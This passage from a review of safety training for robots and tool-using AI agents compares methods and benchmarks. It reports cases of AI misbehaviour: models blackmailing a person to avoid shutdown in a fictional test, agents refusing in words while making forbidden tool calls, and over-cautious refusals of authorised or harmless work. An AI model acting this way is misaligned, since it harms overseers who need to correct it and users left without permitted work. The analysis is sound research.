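| No safety training | 8 / 45.7 | 30 / 22.2 | 45 / 13.2 | 15 / 14.1 | 10 / 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 22 / 2.66 | 34 / 14.6 | 59 / 1.82 | 34 / 8.98 | 34 / 13.4 |
| VisionCBF | 18 / 1.31 | 38 / 12.1 | 24 / 1.22 | 18 / 6.34 | 29 / 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 32 / 1.30 | 54 / 6.90 | 68 / 1.44 | 49 / 5.50 | 45 / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in every environment and the lowest safety cost in all but navigation. VisionCBF, which is based on control barrier functions (rules that keep a system inside a safe boundary), would have been the best choice there on safety cost alone, but it succeeded in only 24% of navigation runs, fewer than the robot with no safety training.

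Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA three times in each environment, and its success rate had a standard deviation of only 3 to 5 percentage points. SafeVLA has a single result per environment. The gap between them is smallest in navigation, where their success rates differ by 9 points (18 of 200 tasks). The difference in cost there (0.38) is not much larger than ShieldVLA's variation between training runs (0.23).

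For the car, Tayal and Nambi also trained a version that used exact distances instead of the frame scores. It succeeded in 38% of runs with a cost of 1.13, so the rough scores performed only slightly worse there.

### What the gate contributes

The most useful experiment keeps the same safety critic and changes only how training uses it. On the wheeled robot, a penalty based on the critic gave 33% success and a cost of 7.80. Using the critic as a gate instead raised success to 54% and lowered the cost to 6.90.

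On this robot, SafeVLA had a success rate of 34% and a safety cost of 14.6. The critic with a penalty almost halved that cost but didn't improve success. Adding the gate then raised success by 21 percentage points and lowered the cost slightly further.

However, this doesn't test the idea that a penalty applied everywhere makes a robot timid. The penalty in this experiment was

$$\lambda \max(0, -Q)$$

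which is already zero wherever the critic's score is positive. Both versions therefore apply safety pressure mainly near danger. The main difference is that the gate also switches off the task reward there, and this appears to be what helped. The comparison with SafeVLA does involve a penalty on the whole run, but it changes the cost signal and the critic at the same time. The experiment also covers only one robot in one simulated room.

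### Graded and yes-or-no safety signals

Tayal and Nambi also replaced the graded margins with a yes-or-no signal of +1 for a safe frame and −5 for a collision, and kept the critic and the gate the same.

| Environment | Yes-or-no signal | Graded signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31 / 2.80 | 54 / 6.90 |
| Navigation | 65 / 1.60 | 68 / 1.44 |
| Fetch | 60 / 7.14 | 49 / 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 25 / 1.20 | 45 / 3.50 |

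The paper reports that the yes-or-no signal made task performance collapse in three of the four environments, but its table shows a large drop in only two. In those two, the robots also had less than half the safety cost, so they were more cautious. In fetch, the yes-or-no signal had the higher success rate. The graded signal was clearly better on both success and safety cost only in navigation.

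The update formula helps explain the caution. If a robot is $k$ steps from a collision that it won't avoid, and every frame until then scores +1, the value is $1 - 6\gamma^k$. For the wheeled robot, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the value is negative for the last 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds. A graded margin can stay high until the obstacle is close, so recovery begins later and the robot has more time for the task.

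### Checking the main claims

The *ShieldVLA* abstract reports an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA. The reductions in the results table are 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74%, which average about 47%. The 57% figure is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost for the car is zero, as one sentence in the paper states, rather than 1.3, as the table shows. The claimed average gain in success of 13 percentage points matches the table.

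SafeVLA's 59% success in navigation also looks low next to the 86.5% in its own paper, probably because Zhang and colleagues count a run as a success even if the robot hits things on the way. The two papers report almost the same cost (1.85 and 1.82), and roughly the same cost under changed colours and lighting, so they probably tested very similar policies. If so, about 68% of SafeVLA's successful navigation runs and about 53% of its successful fetches had no violations.

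The two tests differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of SPOC that processes images with a network called DINOv2, while Tayal and Nambi describe a version that uses SigLip. The fetch tests had 172 and 200 tasks.

The robot with no safety training doesn't fit the explanation. It had 45% success and a cost of 13.2 in navigation, and 15% and 14.1 in fetch. In the SafeVLA paper, where violations didn't count against success, SPOC had almost the same results (43% and 13.5 in navigation, 14% and 14.0 in fetch). A robot with 13 violations per run should do noticeably worse under the stricter definition. For the car, the appendix also defines success as simply reaching the goal. Tayal and Nambi may not have used the strict definition throughout, which makes comparisons between the rows less certain. *SafeDojo* avoids this problem by reporting success and safe success separately.

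ShieldVLA also exceeded its cost limit in two environments. The wheeled robot's cost was 6.90 against a limit of 3.0, and the arm's was 3.50 against a limit of 2.0. Test runs for the wheeled robot could last four times as long as training runs, which may explain why it exceeded the limit. The arm's costs are harder to interpret because its runs should end at the first contact with the cylinder, yet the average cost without safety training was 45.

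When colours and lighting were both changed in tests, SafeVLA's navigation cost rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes, so the gate acts earlier. The result may still be real, but this explanation can't be right, because the gate acts only during training.

All five environments are simulated. Tayal and Nambi make no formal safety guarantee, since the critic is an estimate trained on other estimates. The critic also learns only from situations the robot reaches in training, so it may miss rare dangers.

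### Returning to the step that went wrong

ShieldVLA estimates danger at every step. SafeBranch, by Lee and colleagues, instead finds the step that caused a violation and trains a planner on a better choice at that step. The planner picks one household action at a time, such as "wipe" or "turn off".

In one example, the planner has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel while the fan is running:

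1. The planner wets the towel and proposes wiping the fan.
2. Before the action happens, the simulator checks it against the task's safety rules and finds a fire hazard.
3. GPT-4o looks at the scene and the rule, and advises turning the fan off first.
4. The simulator returns to the state before the proposal, and the planner chooses again with this advice. It turns the fan off.
5. SafeBranch deletes the advice and saves the two choices as a pair, with "turn off the fan" as the better one.

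Other violations are clear only at the end of a run. In the same task, the planner cleans the fan but leaves the tap running. GPT-4o then reviews the whole run, picks the step to return to, and advises turning off the tap.

Lee and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

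where $y^+$ is the safe action, $y^-$ is the unsafe one, $\pi_0$ is the planner before this stage of training, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose training raises the probability of turning the fan off from 10% to 40% and lowers that of wiping it from 60% to 30%. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. Both probabilities apply to the same moment, so nothing else in the run affects the comparison.

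Deleting the advice from the training data roughly doubled the planner's rate of safe success. When Lee and colleagues left the advice in and then tested the planner without it, the rate was 13.8%, compared with 28.1% for the normal version. In one case, the planner justified its action by citing guidance that wasn't in its instructions.

### Data and results

The safety checks flagged 853 problems in 608 simulated runs, about two-thirds of them at the end of a run. These problems produced 753 pairs. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, filtered the pairs with an AI judge and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 633 pairs, 475 of them from training tasks. They estimate that this method produced usable pairs about five times as fast as sampling many runs and waiting for suitable pairs to occur.

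The share of tasks completed safely rose from 3.1% to 28.1%, or from 1 to 9 of 32 tasks. Most of this improvement didn't depend on comparing safe and unsafe actions, since a planner that only imitated the safe actions completed 7 tasks safely.

The team also altered the original tasks to make two larger tests. The figures are safe success rates.

| Test | Before training | Imitating safe actions | SafeBranch |
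|---|---|---|---|
| An extra object in the scene (147 tasks) | 5.1% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| An unfamiliar target object (138 tasks) | 4.8% | 43.4% | 46.9% |

The pairs did help the planner handle more of the individual hazards. With an extra object in the scene, it satisfied 58.9% of the safety requirements, compared with 39.0% after imitation alone. But the altered tasks keep their original safety rules, so they test the planner on unfamiliar objects more than on unfamiliar dangers.

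The 28.1% result is also probably too high. Lee and colleagues trained the planner once, then chose the best saved version, from training step 30, based on the same 32 tasks used for the reported results. By step 50, safe success was 16.1%, and by step 150 it was 3.4%, with overall success down to 31%.

The planner did better when GPT-4o checked it as it worked, completing 13 of the 32 tasks safely. Training had therefore given the planner only part of the benefit GPT-4o could provide.

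### What each method needs

| | ShieldVLA (navigation) | SafeBranch |
|---|---|---|
| What it trains | Individual movements | A planner's choice of next action |
| Safety information | Camera frames and one safe-or-unsafe label per run | Safety rules for each task that a simulator can check |
| Help from other models | Qwen3-VL-8B scores frames | GPT-4o finds the mistake and gives advice |
| Returning to an earlier state | Not needed | Needed |
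| Experience | 15 million steps | 608 runs |
| Main computing cost | 400 GPU-hours | 67 GPU-hours and 1,875 GPT-4o calls |

SafeBranch suits semantic hazards, such as using a wet towel on a running fan, where the safe choice is a different action. It helps little when the action is right but the hand should pass five centimetres further from a glass. ShieldVLA can adjust movements like that, but most of its questions about camera frames concern distance and contact, so handling the fan example would require adding questions about wet towels and electricity.

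Both methods would also be harder to use on a physical robot. ShieldVLA would need new calibration for real camera images and enough close calls to learn where danger begins. SafeBranch couldn't return a real kitchen to an earlier state. Lee and colleagues suggest that an operator could block an unsafe action and supply a safe one, which would produce the same kind of pair of unsafe and safe actions. For recoverable mistakes, a person could put the objects back and let the robot try again. Mistakes that can't be undone, such as putting a phone in the sink, would have to stay in the simulator.

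## Human corrections, written rules and AI judges as sources of safety feedback

Outside a simulator, no program can check every contact a robot makes, so the safety signal has to come from somewhere else.

| Source | Information available | Main expense | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who takes over | The live scene, including trouble about to happen | Expert time for every robot | Misses hazards the person doesn't notice |
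| Written rules, applied by a model | An image or description, and an instruction | Drafting and review, plus delay if the rules are long | Refusals when a rule is too broad |
| An AI judge | Camera frames | Computing time | False alarms discourage activity |

### People who take over

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used human corrections to train a model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The training method is RECAP, mentioned earlier for its gains in laundry folding and espresso making. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe three steps that developers can repeat:

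1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a line of text that marks each movement as better or worse than a threshold. When the robot is working, the text always asks for the better kind.

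The mark depends on the movement's advantage, which compares the value now with the value 50 steps later:

$$A = V_{\text{later}} - V_{\text{now}} - 50$$

Suppose a robot carrying a glass of water has 400 steps to go, so $V_{\text{now}} = -400$. If it spends the next 50 steps heading straight over a laptop, it has 330 left, and the advantage is $-330 + 400 - 50 = 20$. If it spends those 50 steps starting a detour, it has 370 left, and the advantage is $-20$. With a threshold of zero, training marks the route over the laptop as better.

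That changes if the labels count spills as failures, although a near miss still counts as fast progress. With a 10% chance of a spill and a value of −1,000 for failure, the later value is $0.9 \times (-330) + 0.1 \times (-1{,}000) = -397$, and the advantage drops to −47.

RECAP always marks human corrections as better, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the expert's movements are good, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of corrections varies. Corrections can also make a dangerous situation look safe. If an operator rescues a tilting glass and the attempt ends well, the value function may learn that a tilting glass usually leads to success.

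The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry. Some of the gains needed no corrections. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly used corrections, and its throughput doubled after two rounds, but the experiments don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the robot's own practice.

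Amin and colleagues measured only throughput and success, and didn't report collisions, grip force or near misses, so the effect on safety is unknown. The success labels cover a few kinds of harm. For example, an espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter (the handle that holds the grounds). In box assembly, the robot failed mostly because it ran out of time, so it mainly learned from those labels to be faster.

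Corrections also take a lot of expert time. Each round of box assembly included 360 attempts with an operator stepping in. If every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit, one round would take 60 hours of expert attention for this task alone.

Several later methods try to reduce this effort. HIL-SERL, which Gao and colleagues describe, gradually withdraws human help as the robot improves. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the operator altogether. When an attempt fails, models trained on videos of people propose and rank corrective movements, and the robot learns from the results. Success across seven physical tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The value model estimates how close the robot is to success, so it could favour a correction that knocks over a glass on the way.

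*VLA-Precision* (2026) cites two other methods from the same year. RL Token updates the policy while the robot practises, and EXPO-FT is designed to learn from fewer attempts. Outside developers can now train Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data, through a service announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The hazards those robots learn to avoid will depend partly on the data each developer uploads.

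### Rules written from imagined accidents

A correction applies to one moment, while a written rule can cover many situations, and people can read and change it before the robot moves. Google DeepMind's robot constitutions are lists of such rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate the rules from images:

1. They start with an ordinary picture of a home or office.
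2. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator draws it.
3. Gemini invents situations for the new picture, writes safe and unsafe instructions for each, and adds rules against the unsafe ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A merging step adds a rule to the constitution only if it covers something new and creates no ethical conflict.

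A language model then imagines a case where each rule would give a bad result and revises the rule accordingly. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The revised law tells the robot to minimise harm instead. The team repeated this process up to ten times. They also turned hospital injury reports into test questions, but the robot rules came only from the images.

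In the tests, Gemini decided whether an instruction broke the rules, and its score was how often its answer matched people's judgment of whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second version, the model was told to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

| Rules | Normal test | Good and bad swapped | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 0 |
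| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 370 |
| Two-line "good person" rule, revised once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 929 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, revised twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 12,545 |
| 128 rules from images, revised ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 297,982 |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In the normal test, those 128 rules score only 4.1 percentage points higher than no rules, and the two-line rule does slightly better. The long constitution mainly helps when the model is instructed to behave badly. Even there, the comparison with no rules is uneven, because a model without a constitution has to rely on its own judgment of what is undesirable, which it has been instructed to reverse, while a model with one can check the instruction against a text.

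Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the same benchmark, so the best score probably includes some luck. Revision didn't always improve scores. Five rounds of revision raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The scores also don't show whether the model was too strict or too lenient, because rejecting a safe instruction and accepting a dangerous one count as the same error. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some hospitals but would make a household robot nearly useless.

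A related test used seven dangerous commands for a self-driving vehicle. Some constitutions caught all seven, but a system that rejected every command would get the same result, so this doesn't show whether safe commands would be allowed.

### Training a model to reason about physical limits

Some rules depend on the robot's body. A rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" helps only if the model can tell from a picture which objects are too heavy. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, all with human labels.

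In tests in September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which have since been replaced, identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Recognising risks was also harder in video, where accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last chance to prevent an injury to within half a second in 56% of videos.

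The models did even worse with physical limits. When asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, they broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 new pairs of images and limits. The training examples taught it to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only to allowed objects. Next, they used reinforcement learning to penalize any point that landed on a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of the models compared, and its written reasoning was half as long as before.

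One example suggests that the training may have fixed more than danger recognition. The robot's rules prohibited touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking rope. The original model correctly identified the hot section but then pointed to it, because it had misread the request as asking for forbidden objects. The trained model avoided the hot section, but its reasoning was still inconsistent. It marked the rope coiled on the ground as forbidden in one entry and allowed in another.

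The violation rate also has a familiar weakness, because a model that points to nothing never breaks a limit. A better test would also count the allowed objects the model missed. The same process produced the training data and the test, so the improvement may be smaller on real photographs and on limits worded differently.

The training may have reduced general skill. On a separate pointing test, accuracy fell in all four reported categories, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The range for average accuracy fell from 70.0–75.2% to 67.1–72.7%. Jindal and colleagues report that the difference isn't statistically significant, but the overlapping ranges are wide enough that accuracy could still have dropped by several points.

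### An AI judge's scores in constrained training

The models above judge instructions and pictures. Tetteh and Fleming instead used an AI judge, CLIP, while training simulated cars with a limit on average cost. CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description. The cars drove using only numerical readings, without access to the images or the scores.

CLIP compared each scored frame with descriptions of good driving and of danger. The good-driving score added a small bonus to the reward. The danger score, averaged over a batch of training episodes, adjusted the Lagrange multiplier. The simulator still supplied the actual collision costs.

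The results varied by setting. Each figure is the share of test episodes with a very high cost (above 100):

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, light traffic | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Roads, medium traffic | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Roads, heavy traffic | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Puddles and a moving obstacle | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP helped only in heavy traffic, where the maps were also largest. The gain of 12.2 percentage points is imprecise, because two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by 8.2 points in heavy traffic. Some of the gain may also come from cars driving less.

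Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP could warn of a crash, using frames from 1 to 40 steps before collisions on a simulated race track. CLIP gave a frame before a collision a higher danger score than a frame with no collision coming only 20–45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better at recognising collisions already in progress. They didn't run this test on the roads where harm decreased, so CLIP may have given some warning there.

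But the method couldn't have used a timely warning to adjust the multiplier, because it averages the danger score over a batch. Averaging removes the information about when each danger appeared, even with a perfect judge. The score also had very little weight. On the race track, it had the same effect as lowering the cost limit of 25 by about 0.001.

The bonus acted at every scored step, but it also distinguished poorly between safe and dangerous frames. Its size was

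$$0.1 \times \kappa \times \frac{u^+ + 1}{2}$$

where $u^+$ is the match with good driving and $\kappa$ measures CLIP's confidence. This confidence is high whenever one description fits much better than the other, even if the better fit is danger. Suppose a safe frame matches good driving at 0.28 and danger at 0.25, and a dangerous frame has the two values reversed. With the default settings, $\kappa$ is 0.91 for both. The safe frame earns a bonus of 0.058 and the dangerous one 0.057.

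The bonus can therefore change how a car drives without teaching it to recognise danger. It is also the most likely cause of the improvement in heavy traffic, because the change to the multiplier was negligible. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test whether the confidence weighting mattered in heavy traffic, and they leave the exact cause open.

### How judge errors produce over-caution

Even an accurate judge can make a robot too cautious when danger is rare. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, 1% of them dangerous, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the safe steps and 95% of the dangerous ones.

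| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous steps | 95 | 5 |
| Safe steps | 495 | 9,405 |

The judge flags 590 steps, but only 95 of them (16%) are dangerous. If training applies the same penalty to every flagged step, most of the penalties are for safe behaviour.

Suppose the robot learns to avoid every real danger. All 10,000 steps are now safe, but the judge still wrongly flags 5% of them, so the number of flags falls only from 590 to 500. If the robot instead does half as much work and is no more careful, the number falls to 295. When the penalty for flags is large compared with the reward for the task, training will favour doing less work.

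A cost limit can make this worse. If the designer allows 100 flags per 10,000 steps, even a perfectly safe robot will exceed the limit. The multiplier will keep rising until the robot does almost nothing or finds behaviour that the judge rarely flags.

An AI judge's errors may follow a pattern. For example, a judge that labels every knife a threat could teach a robot to avoid chopping vegetables without affecting its other work, and the judge's average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

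Calibration means adjusting a judge's scores to match how often danger actually occurs. In this example, a flagged step should score about 0.16, because 16% of flagged steps are dangerous, and an unflagged step should score about 0.0005. Over 10,000 steps, these scores add up to about 100, the true number of dangerous steps, so a cost limit again corresponds to a number of dangerous steps.

Calibrated scores also let the designer account for severity. If stopping reduces reward by one unit and would prevent the accident, stopping at a flagged step is worthwhile only when the accident would reduce reward by more than about 6 units. The robot should probably stop for a phone near water and continue despite a possible drip on the tablecloth.

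Sermanet and colleagues used a calibrated violation score in their live demonstration. The score was 0% for cutting a banana in one trial and 92% for cutting a hand, but two examples can't establish that the scores match the actual frequency of violations. ShieldVLA's danger ratings are calibrated in a similar way.

Developers have to repeat the calibration with new human labels as the robot improves. If the robot in the example stops doing anything dangerous, the judge still flags 500 steps, and the old scores add up to about 86. The danger then appears to have fallen by only 14%, when it has actually fallen to zero.

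People can help most by checking the flagged steps. If reviewers made no mistakes, checking those 590 steps instead of all 10,000 would remove the false alarms and keep the 95 real dangers. The five unflagged dangers would be much harder to find. Reviewers who checked 1,000 unflagged steps at random would have only about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the five.

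## Tool-using software agents and the limits of chat-based safety training

A tool-using agent can delete the only copy of a file, email the wrong person or buy something that the shop won't take back. Refusing the task avoids these mistakes but leaves the work undone, so software agents face the same tension between safety and capability as robots. Unlike a robot holding a glass above a laptop, though, a software agent can usually stop and ask, because a file stays where it is while the agent waits for a reply.

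### Proceed, ask or refuse

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks an agent with access to medical records to update Jane Smith's prescription because "she needs a larger dosage of Metformin now", but doesn't give the new dose. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, found an existing order for 1,000 mg twice a day, guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote the order. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose. The paper's scores run from 0 to 3, and a higher safety score means less risk of harm.

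| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with a guessed dose | 3 | 1 |
| Ask for the dose first | 2 | 3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows show the scores the model received, and the third shows typical scores for a refusal. An agent can also get full marks on both by finding out the right dose, perhaps from the patient's doctor, and then making the change. Refusing isn't always safe, though. In another task, the agent has to send firefighters to a burning building.

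Both tasks come from ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark with 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools and generates realistic results, so nothing real gets deleted. Another scores the transcript using a list of likely risks that is hidden from the agent. These scores are rough, and the safety scores had a kappa of 0.478 with human ratings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Training for safety and helpfulness

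Plaut used ToolEmu to test what happens when developers train a model for safety and then for helpfulness. Plaut trained four small models on pairs of transcripts of the same task, drawn from 3,888 transcripts by 27 models. The training method was direct preference optimization, which SafeBranch also uses. Before this training, the four models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

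Safety training made them much more careful, and later helpfulness training undid little of that. Plaut measures this as

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

where each $S$ is the safety score after training on safety and then helpfulness, on helpfulness alone, or on safety alone. If those scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, persistence would be 84%, which was the average in the experiments. In the opposite order, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain survived. The helpfulness training may simply have been weak, a possibility Plaut doesn't rule out.

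Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on the average of the two scores didn't change this, even though the data included transcripts that scored well on both. That version may have needed more examples, since it had at most 3,580 training pairs while the others had more than 10,000.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

Most safety training has taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests in conversation. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of harmful questions but less than 20% of harmful tasks they could carry out with tools.

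Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six newer models tools for handling sensitive data, such as clinical and financial records, and tried to get them to misuse it. Sometimes a model told the user it couldn't help but also made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. The study judged refusals only by the final message, so these cases would include a model that opened a file and then refused to continue because of what it contained. Some of them may therefore be less contradictory than they look.

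With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. This lead came mostly from not using tools, since Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Claude's lead is therefore weak evidence that it could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones.

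### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a more dramatic failure in Claude 4 models. In a fictional scenario, an agent reading a company's email learns that someone plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed this person in up to 96% of runs.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation. A scaled-down version of the training slightly reduced misbehaviour in a smaller model, so the training seems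 to have failed to remove the problem rather than caused it.

Researchers gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An agent resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the response | About 30 million | 3% |
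| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The team elicited the ethical reasoning by adding instructions when generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, as SafeBranch does with GPT-4o's advice. The agent's choice was acceptable with or without the added reasoning, so the difference between 15% and 3% suggests that the explanation matters more than the example of good behaviour.

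In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without approval. Claude declines to choose a number, but suggests automating quick measures that are easy to reverse and requiring a person's approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. Claude wrote both sides of these conversations, then rewrote its answers to fit *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%.

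(The longer account says in its introduction that the advice data reduced the rate to zero. Its later figures imply about 1%.)

Another approach was to train the model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, before teaching it to chat. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a test on a smaller model, versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved through later reinforcement learning.

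The model trained on the advice data also generalised best to unfamiliar situations, with the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour on a broader automated test. Training directly on temptations like those in the main test didn't improve results on the broader test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this direct training and a blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. Anthropic reports that all Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5, have avoided blackmail completely in the original test. Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence of better values in general, because it was also trained on similar scenarios.

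The advice conversations fixed the problem even though they were chat without tools, which complicates the diagnosis that the problem was simply a lack of tool use in safety training. The most direct test of that diagnosis added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, where the tools were never useful. This made the model improve only slightly faster. Missing tool use may matter less than what the conversations teach.

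Kutasov and colleagues give no before-and-after results for coding, tool use or ordinary helpfulness, so it's unknown whether the training reduced capability. Their tests also focus on deliberate wrongdoing such as blackmail, so an agent that passes them could still be careless, for example by guessing a patient's dose.

### Teaching agents which tasks to refuse

AgentAlign adds the missing tool use to safety training. Zhang, Yin and their team started with 240 short sequences of actions, such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it. The same sequence can be part of an attack or of routine maintenance, so they had a language model write both harmful and harmless tasks for each. They then trained models on refusals of the harmful tasks and successful runs of the harmless ones, and tested them on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

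| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Two models improved on harmless tasks while becoming safer, probably because the training data included thousands of examples of good tool use. A prompt telling the untrained Qwen model to reason before each action raised its score even more, to 69.3%. When the team trained Qwen without the harmless examples they had generated, its score fell to about 35% and it refused more harmless tasks.

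Reinforcement learning can fail while appearing to succeed on safety tests. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent separately for choosing safe tools, giving them safe inputs, responding safely and being helpful. Safe RLHF also separates helpfulness from harm, but RUBAS combines its scores with fixed weights. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a tool-use test fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

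With another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS reduced risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly raised tool-use accuracy. Three simpler methods broke the model, which then repeated itself or failed to call tools and had zero tool-use accuracy. Their lower risk scores, including one of 6.9%, therefore don't show better safety.

### Refusing authorised work

Separate tests of safety and tool use can miss an agent that handles ordinary tasks well but refuses anything that looks suspicious. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 groups of four related tasks: an ordinary one, an openly harmful one, an authorised one that looks risky and a forbidden one that looks routine.

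| Model | Authorised but risky-looking tasks completed | Forbidden but routine-looking tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen rows suggest that most of the ordinary version's failures came from caution, because the uncensored version could do the work. Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 with the same safety score, so safety doesn't require a completion rate as low as GPT-5.5's.

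The completion rates would probably be higher in an ordinary office, because Yang and colleagues designed these tasks to look suspicious. An agent could only call a tool or end the run, so stopping to ask for permission would probably count as a failure. AI judges scored the runs from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Their helpfulness scores were within one point of human ratings 91% of the time, but one point can decide whether a run passes.

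Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite the agent's reasoning before each action, to stop a forbidden step or correct a mistaken refusal. This rewriting raised GPT-5.5's completion rate on the authorised tasks to 57.8% without making it less safe on the disguised forbidden tasks. But its safety score across all four types of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so it became less safe on some of the other tasks.

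### Asking for confirmation

Asking could recover much of the work that cautious agents refuse, but only if people read the question. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, an interruption costs $c$, and there is a probability $p$ that the agent's planned action is a mistake that would do harm $H$. If the user catches a fraction $q$ of these mistakes when asked, the average values are

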